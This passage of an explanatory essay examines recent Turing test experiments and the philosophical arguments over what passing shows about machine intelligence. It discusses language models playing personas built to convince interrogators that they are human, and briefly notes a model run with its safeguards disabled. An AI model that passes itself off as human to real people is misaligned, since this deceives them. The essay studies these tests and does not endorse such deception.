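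An equivalence test would put the burden of proof on the claim that interrogators cannot tell the machine from a human. The researchers first decide how large a difference would matter, for example by treating a win rate between 40% and 60% as close enough to 50%. They then run two tests, one to show that the true rate is above 40% and one to show that it is below 60%. The machine passes only if both succeed, which means the 90% confidence interval must fit between the two limits. With this test, a small or sloppy experiment makes passing harder because it widens the interval.

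By that standard, LLaMa does not pass with the undergraduates. Its 90% interval runs from 37% to 53%, so its true win rate could be below 40%. In the fifteen-minute games, the interval is 49% to 62%, which extends past the upper limit, so LLaMa may have won too often to pass. But only the lower limit matters for whether people can find the human, and LLaMa passes that comfortably in these games. These limits are only illustrative. A real equivalence test would have to set them before the experiment, since anyone who has seen the results can choose limits that fit. It would also need more games. If the true win rate were exactly 50%, researchers would need about 270 games for a 90% chance of confirming that it lay between 40% and 60%, and over 1,000 to confirm that it lay between 45% and 55%.

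### When the machine wins too often

GPT-4.5, by contrast, won 73% of its persona games, so interrogators would have been right 73% of the time if they had reversed every verdict. Something in the conversations must therefore have separated the model from the real people, and interrogators responded to it consistently but drew the wrong conclusion. If "indistinguishable" means that nobody could do better than chance, a 73% win rate is as much evidence that the model was distinguishable as a 27% win rate would be.

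The interrogators could not have used this trick themselves, because without feedback they had no reason to distrust their instincts. Reversing the verdict also helps only someone who already knows which kind of machine is in the game. Against ELIZA, for example, reversed verdicts would have been right only 23% of the time, and over all 1,023 five-minute games they would have been slightly less accurate than the real ones.

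Jones and Bergen acknowledge that if interrogators judge a model to be human significantly more often than they do real people, the two might seem distinguishable. They reply that interrogators cannot observe humanlikeness directly and instead compare each witness with their own ideas of how humans and AI behave. A model can beat a real person by behaving more like the interrogator's idea of a human or less like their idea of an AI. Even if both witnesses were people, one might win consistently because of their personality or how they express themselves. A successful machine, they argue, need only seem more human than most people do, much as it might write better poetry than most people.

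This explains how a machine can win more than half of its games. Whether GPT-4.5 is also indistinguishable from people depends on how much people differ in how often they would win, which the experiments did not measure because they never paired two human witnesses. If researchers ran such games and told interrogators that one witness was a machine, the average win rate would have to be 50%, but some people might win much more often. GPT-4.5's score would be within the human range if many people won 70% of their games, and unusual if hardly anyone did.

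The nearest available comparison is Temtsin and colleagues' game between a man and a woman, in which the men won 57% of the time. GPT-4.5 scored higher, which makes it a strong candidate under Turing's rule because the rule sets no upper limit on the score. The same high score makes it a weak candidate under a strict standard of indistinguishability.

Even a win rate of exactly 50% would not prove that interrogators cannot tell the machine from a person. If half of them always judged the machine to be the human because they expected people to be witty, and the other half always chose the real person because they expected people to be dull, the machine would win half of its games even though every interrogator could reliably tell the two apart. Detecting this pattern would require the same interrogator to face the same machine many times, which nobody did.

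### Differences that interrogators missed

Software can find clues in these conversations that people overlooked. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026), which Jones co-wrote, used 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute experiments, leaving out the shortest. The researchers gave automated judges both conversations from a game and asked which one involved a human witness. The original interrogators had been right in 55% of these games.

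The most accurate judge was GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of text from language models. It was right 89% of the time when given only the witnesses' messages. Among general-purpose language models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 78% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 76%.

The persona lowered Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 96% to 59% and the human interrogators' from 69% to 40%, while GPTZero's stayed about the same. The character's slang and professed ignorance evidently misled judges that considered what a witness said and how it behaved, but didn't remove the statistical patterns GPTZero relies on. However, GPTZero identified ELIZA only 59% of the time, because ELIZA does not write like a language model. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified it every time.

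GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model and one of the weaker judges, made the same kind of mistake as the human interrogators. It was right in only 40% of pairs, so reversing its answers would have made it right in 60%, a better result than the interrogators had.

Hager and colleagues note that the best software judges were released after the models they judged and may have been trained on text from those models. Their accuracy might therefore not carry over to newer witnesses. The software's task was also easier in some respects, since it read finished transcripts and didn't have to keep two conversations going. Even so, the witnesses' messages contained enough information to identify the machine in most games, and the interrogators did not use it.

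### Practice, rewards and expertise

People might learn to use such information, but they received no training in the three-party experiments. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* reports that detection in the five-minute experiments got worse as people played more games. It suggests that someone who has just recognised one machine may look for the same behaviour in the next game and miss a machine that behaves differently. Without feedback, playing more games can reinforce bad rules for spotting machines as easily as good ones.

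The participants also had little reason to try hard, because they received no bonus for correct verdicts. The same paper describes a stricter three-party test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants had to pass a short quiz on the instructions, and each person had only one role. The basic payment was 50 cents, and the interrogator and the human witness each earned another 50 cents if the interrogator was right, so both had an interest in exposing the machine. Conversations ran to about 14 messages, compared with a median of 8 in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games.

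According to the paper, an off-the-shelf model that could pass a simpler test failed this one. The simpler test lasted two minutes, used a single chat window and offered no bonus. Because several conditions changed at once, the comparison cannot show how much the bonus mattered. Researchers could measure its effect by offering it to a random half of interrogators and keeping everything else the same.

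Expert interrogators are the most obvious omission, and Jones and Bergen leave testing them to future work. A claim about what people can detect should cover the people most likely to succeed, though Turing might not have minded the omission, because he said in 1952 that the jury should not be expert about machines.

The *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) includes a proposal for finding skilled interrogators. Researchers would run a round of games to see who judges well, then test the machines against the best performers in a second round. If 126 people each guessed at random in four games, about eight would get all four right, and only a second round could separate them from people with real skill. The proposal came without results, so it is still uncertain whether a group of reliable human detectors exists.

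### One character against ordinary people

The models played a character that the researchers had selected for its success, while the human witnesses only had to be themselves. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well as the models if they had played the same character. Giving the persona prompt to half of the human witnesses would test this. If their win rates rose to match GPT-4.5's, the model's advantage would come largely from a good choice of role.

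They also argue that a machine cannot pass with superficial tricks alone, because in a three-party game it must seem more human than half of the real people it meets. That holds if the people use every advantage they have. But a person who answers politely in full sentences can lose to a machine that uses slang and types in lower case. The comparison shows that this character was more convincing than a typical participant's natural manner, but not that the models could pass as an older person, a specialist or somebody the interrogator knows.

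### Older models and longer games

Two other groups ran three-party games and found that interrogators almost always identified the machine. Temtsin and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4.5, in 37 games with no time limit. They held the games in a controlled setting and let interrogators practise with the chat system beforehand. Interrogators identified the machine in 36 of the 37 games. The median game took about 12 minutes, and the researchers suggest that shorter time limits may explain why machines did better in other studies.

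Their own data offer little support for that explanation. Verdicts were not significantly more accurate in longer games, although only one verdict in the computer games was wrong, so any effect of time would have been hard to detect. Interrogators in the PNAS study's fifteen-minute games had more time than the median player used in Canterbury, and both language models still passed.

The choice of model and prompt may matter more. Temtsin and colleagues picked GPT-4 Turbo partly because it cost less than GPT-4. Their prompt asked for formal language with frequent grammatical errors, an odd combination for a student chatting with a stranger. It also told the model to pause before answering, which a language model cannot do just by producing text. Unless the software added a delay, quick replies could have revealed that it was a machine. Jones and Bergen's interrogators also identified the human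 in 79% of games against GPT-4o, an older model that played without the persona.

Restrepo Echavarria (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, reported a similar outcome on a much smaller scale. Interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten seven-minute games because it seemed more intellectually capable than an individual human. The persona prompt guards against this by having the model claim to know little.

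Ten games are too few for a precise estimate, and an exact 95% interval for nine correct verdicts out of ten runs from about 56% to almost 100%. As Temtsin and colleagues describe it, Restrepo Echavarria concluded that ChatGPT-4 had a 0.98% probability of passing the test. That figure is the chance that interrogators who were only guessing would get exactly nine out of ten right, not the probability that the model would pass. Such a low chance is fair evidence that the interrogators were not guessing. Neither study contradicts the later results for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, because neither tested those models or that persona.

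Temtsin and colleagues also object to the fifteen-minute limit. They point out that interrogators came closer to 50% accuracy in these games than in the five-minute ones, and ask whether more time would have taken them above 50%. That question remains open. Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or more, and a long-standing bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor requires interviews that last for hours. Temtsin and colleagues also argue that any fixed limit lets a machine face fewer questions by using up time with long answers. This objection does not fit these models well, since the persona called for short messages.

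### Spoken conversation

In 2025, people could still tell machines from humans by their speech. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems that listen and reply in speech, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Volunteers recorded conversations with them, mostly between 20 and 60 seconds long. Another 397 people listened to recordings and made 2,968 judgments about whether one of the speakers was human or machine.

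Listeners judged the systems human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for real people speaking Chinese. The researchers had made detection harder by discarding recordings in which a system revealed that it was not human and by evening out the pauses between speakers. The systems scored close to humans for logical coherence and for remembering what the other speaker had said, but their regular rhythm, weak emphasis and lack of "ums" and breathing sounds made them sound less human.

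In the voice study, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time and the least familiar 64%. Jones and Bergen found no such pattern in text, perhaps because speech contains clues that people learn to recognise through ordinary use. The voice study was not a full Turing test, because listeners judged short recordings one at a time and could not question anyone.

### Reading conversations and taking part in them

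A study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026 illustrates how much it matters whether judges can ask questions. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap between humans and AI* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) compared responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems. According to the research index Frontier, 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges took part in 72,191 tests. The tasks included conversation, image captions, word association and naming the main colour in a picture. In most tests, judges saw a single response or a finished conversation, which is why the researchers call the tests "Turing-like".

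The Russian journalist Antipov (2026) reports more of the results in *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей*. Judges who read exchanges from conversations labelled 47% of the machine's replies as AI and took the other 53% for human. They judged 66% of the human replies to be human, so the machines fooled them more often than not but still seemed less human than people did. Jones and Bergen found almost the same gap for GPT-4 in their 2024 two-party test.

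The gap was smaller for whole conversations. According to Antipov, judges accepted 64% of conversations between two people as human and 57% of those between two AI systems, a difference that was not statistically significant. As with LLaMa, that result alone does not show that the two were equivalent.

The AI judges were usually more accurate than the human ones. Most of them were simple classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort items into categories. In one task, judges decided whether a person or an algorithm had produced a sequence of eye movements over a picture. Antipov reports that human judges recognised the artificial sequences 50% of the time, while the classifiers did so 80% of the time. The comparison was uneven, though, because the researchers trained the AI judges for most tasks but did not train the human judges.

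Zhang and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which human judges received feedback and a classifier learned from only as many examples as they had seen. People then did better at telling human from machine answers about colours, but the classifier kept its lead in the eye-movement task and an object-recognition task. So practice explains part of the classifier's advantage, though evidently not all of it.

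The study's live test came closer to Turing's design, with judges questioning a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The judges made no mistakes in ten conversations. They asked about family, feelings and personal experience, and the model's typical refusals to answer sometimes gave it away. Typing speed and message length gave further clues. Still, ten correct verdicts out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 70%. Judges did make mistakes in a follow-up with 28 people and 188 tests, which used Llama 3 70B with its safeguards disabled. Live questioning helped people identify an old model that refused questions, but it did not always work against one that would answer them.

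### The claim that survives

There is good evidence for a narrow version of the claim. Untrained adults who chat by text for five to fifteen minutes, with no feedback on their verdicts, cannot reliably pick out the real person when GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 plays this character. With GPT-4.5, they usually pick the model. Prolific participants could not reliably pick out the real person against LLaMa either, but undergraduates played too few games to show whether they could. There is no comparable evidence about experts, people who have practised with feedback, or conversations lasting hours. The strictest version of the claim, that nothing in the text separates the models from people, is false, because GPTZero could usually distinguish them.

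## Why was passing the test taken as evidence of intelligence, and what were the objections?

When interrogators mistake a model for a person, we learn something about their verdicts. To learn anything about the model's intelligence, we need an argument that connects the two. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, sets out that argument as two premises, which in plain words are:

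1. If a machine passes a Turing test, it gives sensible replies to what the interrogator types.
2. If a machine gives sensible replies to what an interrogator types, it is intelligent.

"Intelligent" here means able to think or reason at all, rather than cleverer than other people. The argument is appealing partly because it resembles ordinary measurement. Shieber (2004) points out that we check whether something is a metre long by holding it against an object of that length and looking for a difference. In the same way, the Turing test compares a machine with a person, whom we already take to be intelligent.

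Most of the objections attack the second premise, and how much damage they do depends on how strong a connection it claims.

### Three readings of a pass

The strongest reading of the test defines "intelligent" as being able to pass it. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), objects that this makes the test infallible. Nobody could ask whether a machine that passed was really intelligent, or whether one that failed did so for some irrelevant reason. The definition also has an odd consequence for the 2025 results. Among the undergraduates, GPT-4.5 passed with the persona prompt and failed without it, so a few paragraphs of instructions would have made it intelligent.

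On a weaker reading, passing is sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, so an intelligent thing may still fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* gives the example of a machine that refuses to lie on moral grounds, which an interrogator could expose by asking whether it was a machine. According to Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), Turing defended only the claim that passing is sufficient. One example of something unintelligent that passes would refute that claim, and the example could be imaginary if the claim is about the concept of intelligence.

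In 1976, the philosopher James Moor proposed a third reading, on which passing the test is inductive evidence of intelligence. Such evidence can be strong and still be overturned by later discoveries, such as learning that a hidden person had been running the machine by remote control. Imaginary counterexamples do little harm to this reading, because it depends on what kinds of thing are likely to pass in practice. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* notes that any reading on which passing does not logically guarantee intelligence shares this advantage.

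Moor also doubted that Turing could replace the question about thinking with the game. If the original question is too meaningless to discuss, he argued, we cannot judge whether the replacement is a good one. A computer that learns to play another game interests us only if we can learn something about thinking from its success.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the inductive reading as a matter of degree. A pass is stronger evidence of intelligence if the conversations are long, the interrogators and human witnesses are skilled, and there are many games with different people. The 2025 experiments had many games with different people but did poorly on conversation length and participants' skill. This reading also answers the worry that an unintelligent machine might pass by luck, because a lucky streak becomes less likely with each additional game.

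### Dennett's quick probe

The best-known defence of the test came from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Can Machines Think?*, a chapter of 1985. He thought the test quite strong enough as Turing had conceived it and, in a line that Shieber quotes, defied anyone to improve on it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An intelligent being can do indefinitely many things, so no practical test can check them all.
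2. A short test can stand in for the rest if nothing could do well on it without also being able to do the rest.
3. Unrestricted conversation is a test of this kind, because the interrogator can raise any subject and the machine cannot know which one is coming.
4. A machine that passes must therefore be able to do a great many other intelligent things.
5. Wide ability of this kind is good enough reason to say that something thinks.

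Dennett's "quick-probe assumption" is that nothing could pass the test without being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. Steps 3 and 4 both depend on it. The first two steps are hard to dispute, and the last is close to how we treat each other.

He illustrated the idea with a quick test for great cities. A city counts as great if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. None of these makes a city great, but a city that offers all of them will normally offer much else.

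To show why conversation can test such a wide range of knowledge, Dennett borrowed an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In the sentence "The committee denied the group a parade permit because they advocated violence", most readers take "they" to mean the group. Changing "advocated" to "feared" makes "they" refer to the committee. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a program that knew only grammar would have to guess. Readers choose correctly because they know what permits are for, who asks for them and what officials worry about.

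An interrogator could invent a new example on any subject, such as cookery, divorce or football, and ask the witness to explain the answer. A programmer could not list every possible example in advance. In 1985, when programs handled language well only within narrow topics, it was reasonable to think that a machine would have to know a great deal about the world, and reason with that knowledge, to answer such questions well.

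The assumption depends on interrogators who probe, since a visitor who never asks about the orchestra learns nothing about the city. It is also less reliable when someone has prepared for the test. Dennett saw that a small town could get onto his list by hiring musicians and athletes and renting a Rembrandt. *The flawed Turing test*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, makes the same point about machines. If a machine designed to track rats across a city passed a Turing test, its success would be astonishing and very good evidence of intelligence. Success would be weaker evidence if the machine had been designed to pass. The language models of 2025 fall between these two cases. Their makers trained them for general use, but the researchers chose the persona prompt because models won games with it.

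In 1964, the philosopher Keith Gunderson attacked the link between conversation and wider ability. He compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when all it does is suck up dust. He argued that thinking involves many abilities, and that success at one game is only one of them. He added that a machine might succeed at the game for reasons other than intelligence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with essentially the quick-probe assumption. Conversation draws on many skills that are useful elsewhere, such as memory, arithmetic and knowledge of politics and the rules of games. The entry therefore calls it inconceivable that a machine could be startlingly good at the imitation game and bad at everything else. This argument is persuasive if interrogators test those skills. But the 2025 experiments at least partly support Gunderson's second complaint,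 because the persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate by changing how the model presented itself, without making it more capable.

### Block's machine of stored replies

Block imagines a very large team of programmers who write down every conversation that two people could type in an hour, and keep those in which one side's contributions are all sensible. To make the replies consistent, they might give the answers that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give. They store these conversations in a machine. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and types out the next line. After each later message, it repeats the search for conversations that match everything so far.

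This machine would pass any test of up to an hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun beforehand. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games would be brilliant, but we would learn nothing from them about his own ability.

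Block attacks the second premise, but first he strengthens it. He supposes that a "sensible" reply could be defined without relying on human judges, and he requires the machine to be capable of answering anything it might have been asked, not just what one interrogator happened to ask. His machine still meets the requirement. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, so no test of behaviour alone can be sufficient.

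Some philosophers dispute Block's example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the machine processes information, though inefficiently, and may deserve to be called intelligent to some degree. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's use of language, not its internal workings, reveals its lack of intelligence. If so, Block has not shown that we need to examine those workings.

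The more common reply is that nobody could build it. Block raises this himself, with a rough calculation. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical English sentences of 20 words. If 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100, there would be 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The encyclopedia cites a count by the computer scientist Drew McDermott of about 10<sup>22278</sup> entries for a conversation of 50 exchanges.

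Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That answer works against the first two readings of a pass but has little force against the inductive reading, because if no such machine can exist, we need not worry that one is taking the test.

### How long a memorising machine could last

Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle, then asks how long a conversation would be needed to rule out memorisation in practice. Written English carries roughly one bit of information per character, or five bits per word, and each extra bit doubles the number of things an interrogator might have said. A machine that has memorised a reply to each of them needs twice as much storage. Put the other way round, doubling the storage lets the machine survive one more bit of conversation, which is about a fifth of a word. At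 a speaking rate of 200 words a minute, the limit is:

longest test in seconds = log<sub>2</sub>(storage in bits) / 16.7

In 2006 Shieber calculated that a machine storing 10<sup>200</sup> bits, far more than the roughly 10<sup>120</sup> the universe is estimated to hold, would run out of stored replies after about 40 seconds. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, lowered the limit to about 27 seconds by accounting for the time a signal takes to cross the machine, since an answer stored light years away would arrive too late. For a machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, the limit was 5.6 seconds.

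LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models tested in 2025, has 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 trillion bits. By the same formula, a machine of that size that only looked up complete stored exchanges, like Block's, could handle fewer than nine words from the interrogator. LLaMa kept up conversations for fifteen minutes, so it must have been doing something else.

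Shieber also argues that a limited number of games can reveal a general ability. He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from theoretical computer science, in which one party asks another random questions until the chance of being fooled is negligible. Suppose a machine replies sensibly to at least three-quarters of 1,000 randomly chosen sequences of messages. The chance that it could handle fewer than half of all possible sequences is then about one in 10<sup>27</sup>.

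This works only if the questions are a random sample of everything an interrogator might say, and real interrogators don't choose questions that way. Those in the 2025 experiments kept returning to small talk, so their verdicts are good evidence that the models could manage small talk but much weaker evidence about anything else.

Shieber's calculation also rules out only complete memorisation. Block had suggested a smaller hybrid, with a modest store of conversations and a bag of tricks like ELIZA's, which might do as well as most people because most people get bored, misread questions and ramble. McDermott (2014), in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test*, insists that anyone using the look-up argument must stick to an exhaustive table rather than vaguely imagined tricks. That seems fair, because only the table is certain to pass. But the hybrid is the more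 serious worry for an actual experiment, and calculations about storage cannot resolve it. Shieber claims only that Block's argument fails, and accepts that another argument against the test might succeed.

### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese in a room with a set of rules for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person follows the rules, which are in effect a computer program, and returns answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding any of the Chinese. Since a computer also only manipulates symbols according to rules, Searle concluded that running a program is never enough to produce understanding.

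Searle, like Block, disputes the second premise, but his argument applies to every program, however sophisticated. Block objects only to one trivial kind of processing and allows that a computer with real methods for learning and solving problems could be intelligent.

Searle's Chinese room argument also concerns understanding, not competence. Searle stipulates that the room answers perfectly well, so he does not dispute Dennett's claim that passing requires wide ability. The argument matters to someone who wants to know whether a machine means what it writes, but not to someone who wants to know whether it could draft a contract or find an error in a proof.

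The usual reply to Searle is that the person is only one part of the system, and the whole, including the rules and any records it keeps, might understand Chinese even though the person does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that our intuition becomes less certain if we put the room inside a robot with senses and let it revise its own rules. Shieber calls Searle's argument an article of faith, too vague to argue against.

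Another reply starts from how we judge other people. We never observe anyone else's understanding directly, and *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (Harnad, 1991) points out that in practice we all rely on some form of Turing test. This makes it awkward to demand more of a machine. But the reply isn't decisive, because we also know that other people have brains and histories like our own, which we don't know about a computer.

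According to the encyclopedia, Searle's conclusion is compatible with the test being a good one. If programs can't think but can't pass either, a pass would still be a reliable sign of thought. The 2025 results make it harder to hold both views, at least for short conversations, because programs did pass. Anyone who accepts Searle's conclusion now has to say that a program can pass the short test without understanding.

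### Gullible judges and null results

The first premise, that a machine which passes has given sensible replies, depends on the judges. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private. Block cites this to show how easily people see a mind in a simple program, and thinks it silly to let the nature of thought depend on how gullible people are. Judges can also wrongly reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical.

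Defenders reply that ELIZA's early users had no reason to be suspicious, whereas an interrogator knows that one of the witnesses is a machine and is trying to identify it. The 2025 results partly support this reply. Interrogators in the five-minute games still took ELIZA for the human 23% of the time, so suspicion did not fully protect them, but ELIZA fell far short of passing. A more elaborate program could exploit the same weakness more successfully. The objection is therefore much stronger against the claim that passing guarantees intelligence than against the claim that passing is evidence of it.

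In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford criticized the test's design. Their main complaint was that it tries to confirm a null hypothesis, that there is no difference between the machine and a person. When an experiment finds no difference, a critic can always say that the judges did not look hard enough or ask the right questions, so the result cannot settle the argument.

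The encyclopedia answers that the test is supposed to overlook some differences. Turing specified average interrogators and typed messages so that irrelevant clues would not decide the result. This removes clues such as a machine's voice, but it does not help when interrogators don't ask relevant questions about knowledge and reasoning. Equivalence testing can address the statistical part of Hayes and Ford's complaint by making small experiments harder to pass, but no statistical method can make up for questions the interrogators didn't ask.

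Hayes and Ford also argued that the test can detect only complete success. In Turing's original game, they said, a man who sounded unfeminine in one remark out of ten would nearly always lose. That depends on the length of the conversation. If each reply has a 10% chance of giving him away, he gets through four replies without a slip 66% of the time, eleven replies 31% of the time, and fifty replies about 0.5% of the time. Interrogators saw roughly four replies from each witness in the five-minute games and eleven in the fifteen-minute games. Hayes and Ford were right about long tests, but an imperfect imitator can often get through games as short as the ones people have actually played.

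Some of their other claims are weaker. They said half of humanity would fail the test, because in a game between two people the interrogator must call one of them a machine. But losing such a game does not show that a person lacks intelligence, since passing was never a necessary condition for it. The encyclopedia also suggests asking judges for probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, which would allow for partial success. Jones and Bergen's confidence ratings could be used this way.

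### French's unconscious associations

The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in 1990 that the test is too hard. He did not dispute that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but he argued that nothing could pass without the unconscious associations people acquire by living as humans. He considered the test virtually useless because it would reject every other kind of intelligence.

French proposed questions that would expose the lack of such associations. Some rely on reaction times. People recognise a string of letters as a word more quickly if they have just seen a related word, so an interrogator who knew the typical human times could compare them with a witness's. Others ask for ratings, such as how good a name "Flugblogs" is for a breakfast cereal or "Flugly" for a teddy bear, or whether pens make better weapons than grand pianos make wheelbarrows. Nobody learns the answers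 to such questions, but French expected people from the same culture to answer similarly. He thought it almost impossible to list the associations behind their answers, let alone program them into a machine.

The reaction-time test is easy to counter, because an organiser can hide the timing of replies just as Turing's teleprinter hid voices. Jones and Bergen added delays to the models' messages, which would have spoilt most attempts to measure reaction times.

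The ratings are a better test, although people may agree on them less than French supposed. One of the encyclopedia entry's writers thinks "Flugly" a terrible name for a teddy bear, because it resembles the slang word "fugly". The entry suggests that a machine able to learn might acquire these associations much as children do. Language models make this more plausible, because they learn from enormous amounts of text by people who have the associations, and so may pick up many of them without having lived a human life.

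French predicted that no machine could pass the test without having lived a human life. The 2025 results show that he was wrong if the test means a short conversation with ordinary interrogators. His reason was that certain questions would give any such machine away. The experiments hardly tested this, because few interrogators asked such questions. The closest strategy that Jones and Bergen describe was typing nonsense words to see how the witnesses reacted. Few people tried it, but it was among the most effective strategies, which slightly supports French's reasoning, even if it is only a correlation.

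A fair test of French's claim would need a set of items that people had already rated, so that interrogators could compare a witness's ratings with the human average. Interrogators would also need enough time to ask about many items, because a human witness may have some odd tastes too. Researchers could give the set to a random half of the interrogators and compare the two groups. If the interrogators with the set reliably identified the human, French would be right about how a well-informed interrogator could expose the machine. If the models still passed, that would be strong evidence against his central claim.

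### Too little, or the wrong thing

Block, Searle, Gunderson and critics who worry about gullible judges argue that a pass would prove too little. They describe things that could pass while lacking thought, understanding or wider ability, so a machine's success in 2025 does not count against their objections. Hayes and Ford, in their complaint about null results, similarly argue that a pass may reflect weak questioning.

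French argued that the test wrongly demands resemblance to human beings. Hayes and Ford largely agreed, calling the test parochial and so difficult to pass that nobody could seriously adopt it as a research goal. The 2025 result matters more to these critics' case, because they expected the difficulty of imitating people to prevent machines from passing.

The critics who call the test too easy and those who call it too hard have different interrogators in mind, so their objections don't conflict. A machine needs little ability to get through five minutes of small talk, while a psychologist using French's ratings might test for things that have nothing to do with intelligence. Dennett's argument assumes an interrogator who uses open conversation to test knowledge and reasoning and ignores human quirks. Few interrogators in the 2025 experiments questioned the witnesses this way.

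## How did the test come to say less about intelligence?

Moor reads a pass as evidence of intelligence, and the same evidence can be strong in one period and weak in another. We need a measure of its strength to say how much it has weakened. Turing used one while breaking German codes in 1940 or 1941, about a decade before he described the imitation game.

### Turing's unit of evidence

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of that result if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 means the result isn't evidence for or against the hypothesis.

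Turing explained the idea in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a wartime paper that stayed secret for decades. Suppose that one man in five dies of heart failure, that two-thirds of those men die in bed, and that only a quarter of other men do. If we learn that a man died in bed, the likelihood ratio for heart failure is 2/3 divided by 1/4, or about 2.7. We then update our belief with this rule:

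new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. In this case they rise from 1/4 to 2/3, so the probability of heart failure rises from 20% to 40%.

Codebreakers had to combine many small pieces of evidence, so Turing worked with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. He called a likelihood ratio of 10 a ban and a tenth of a ban a deciban:

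weight in decibans = 10 × log<sub>10</sub>(likelihood ratio)

The statistician I. J. Good was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, traces the name "deciban" to the town of Banbury, where printers produced the sheets on which the codebreakers entered their scores. Ten decibans of evidence multiply the odds by 10, three roughly double them, and one multiplies them by about 5/4. In *Weight of Evidence*, Good considered one deciban about the smallest amount of evidence that human judgement can notice.

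### The same pass with two different weights

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose "generally intelligent" means able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do, and that before the test we give a system a 5% chance of being generally intelligent. The table compares a test that generally intelligent systems pass far more often than other systems with a test that many other systems also pass.

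| | Strong test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pass if generally intelligent | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Chance of a pass if not | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 80 | 1.4 |
| Weight of a pass | 19 decibans | 1.5 decibans |
| 5% belief after a pass | 81% | 7% |
| 5% belief after a failure | 1% | 3% |

Almost all of the difference comes from the second row. Changing only that figure, from 0.01 to 0.5, reduces the weight of a pass from 19 decibans to 2, while changing only the first row, from 0.8 to 0.7, reduces it by about half a deciban. A pass therefore loses most of its weight as evidence when systems without general intelligence begin to pass.

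Good reports that Turing also judged whether a procedure was worth carrying out by calculating its expected weight of evidence, the average number of decibans it would produce in favour of the truth. With the invented figures, the strong test would produce an average of 13.8 decibans when given to a generally intelligent system, and the weak test would produce 0.4.

GPT-4.5's win rate was significantly above 50%, so luck is a poor explanation for its success. But statistical significance doesn't measure how often a system without general intelligence would achieve the same win rate by being good at imitation, and running more games wouldn't change that.

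Nobody knows the real values for the first two rows, because there is no set of systems that everyone agrees are generally intelligent. We can only look for evidence that the Turing test has moved from the first column towards the second.

### A new route to passing

A warning in Turing's wartime paper also applies to Dennett's quick-probe assumption. In one example, Turing finds the same two letters in the same position in three messages and calculates odds of about 60 to 1 that the cipher has a rule requiring them. He then calls this argument partly fallacious because it compares only two explanations, a fixed rule and pure chance, when there might be "other theories not yet suggested".

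Dennett similarly contrasted a machine that knew a great deal about the world with one that relied on prepared answers or knew only grammar. His argument did not cover a system that learns to continue human conversations from an enormous number of examples. Such a system can give a convincing account of a dull shift at work because many people have written about theirs. If it can do this but can't do many other things that require intelligence, an unintelligent system is more likely to pass.

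How much passing the test shows about intelligence depends on whether the ability to seem human can develop separately from other abilities. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) concluded from its conversation tests that a model imitated people better if it was larger, was trained specifically on conversations and had a memory of what people had said earlier. Size usually helps with other tasks too, so in models of that generation the ability to seem human probably still grew alongside other abilities to some extent.

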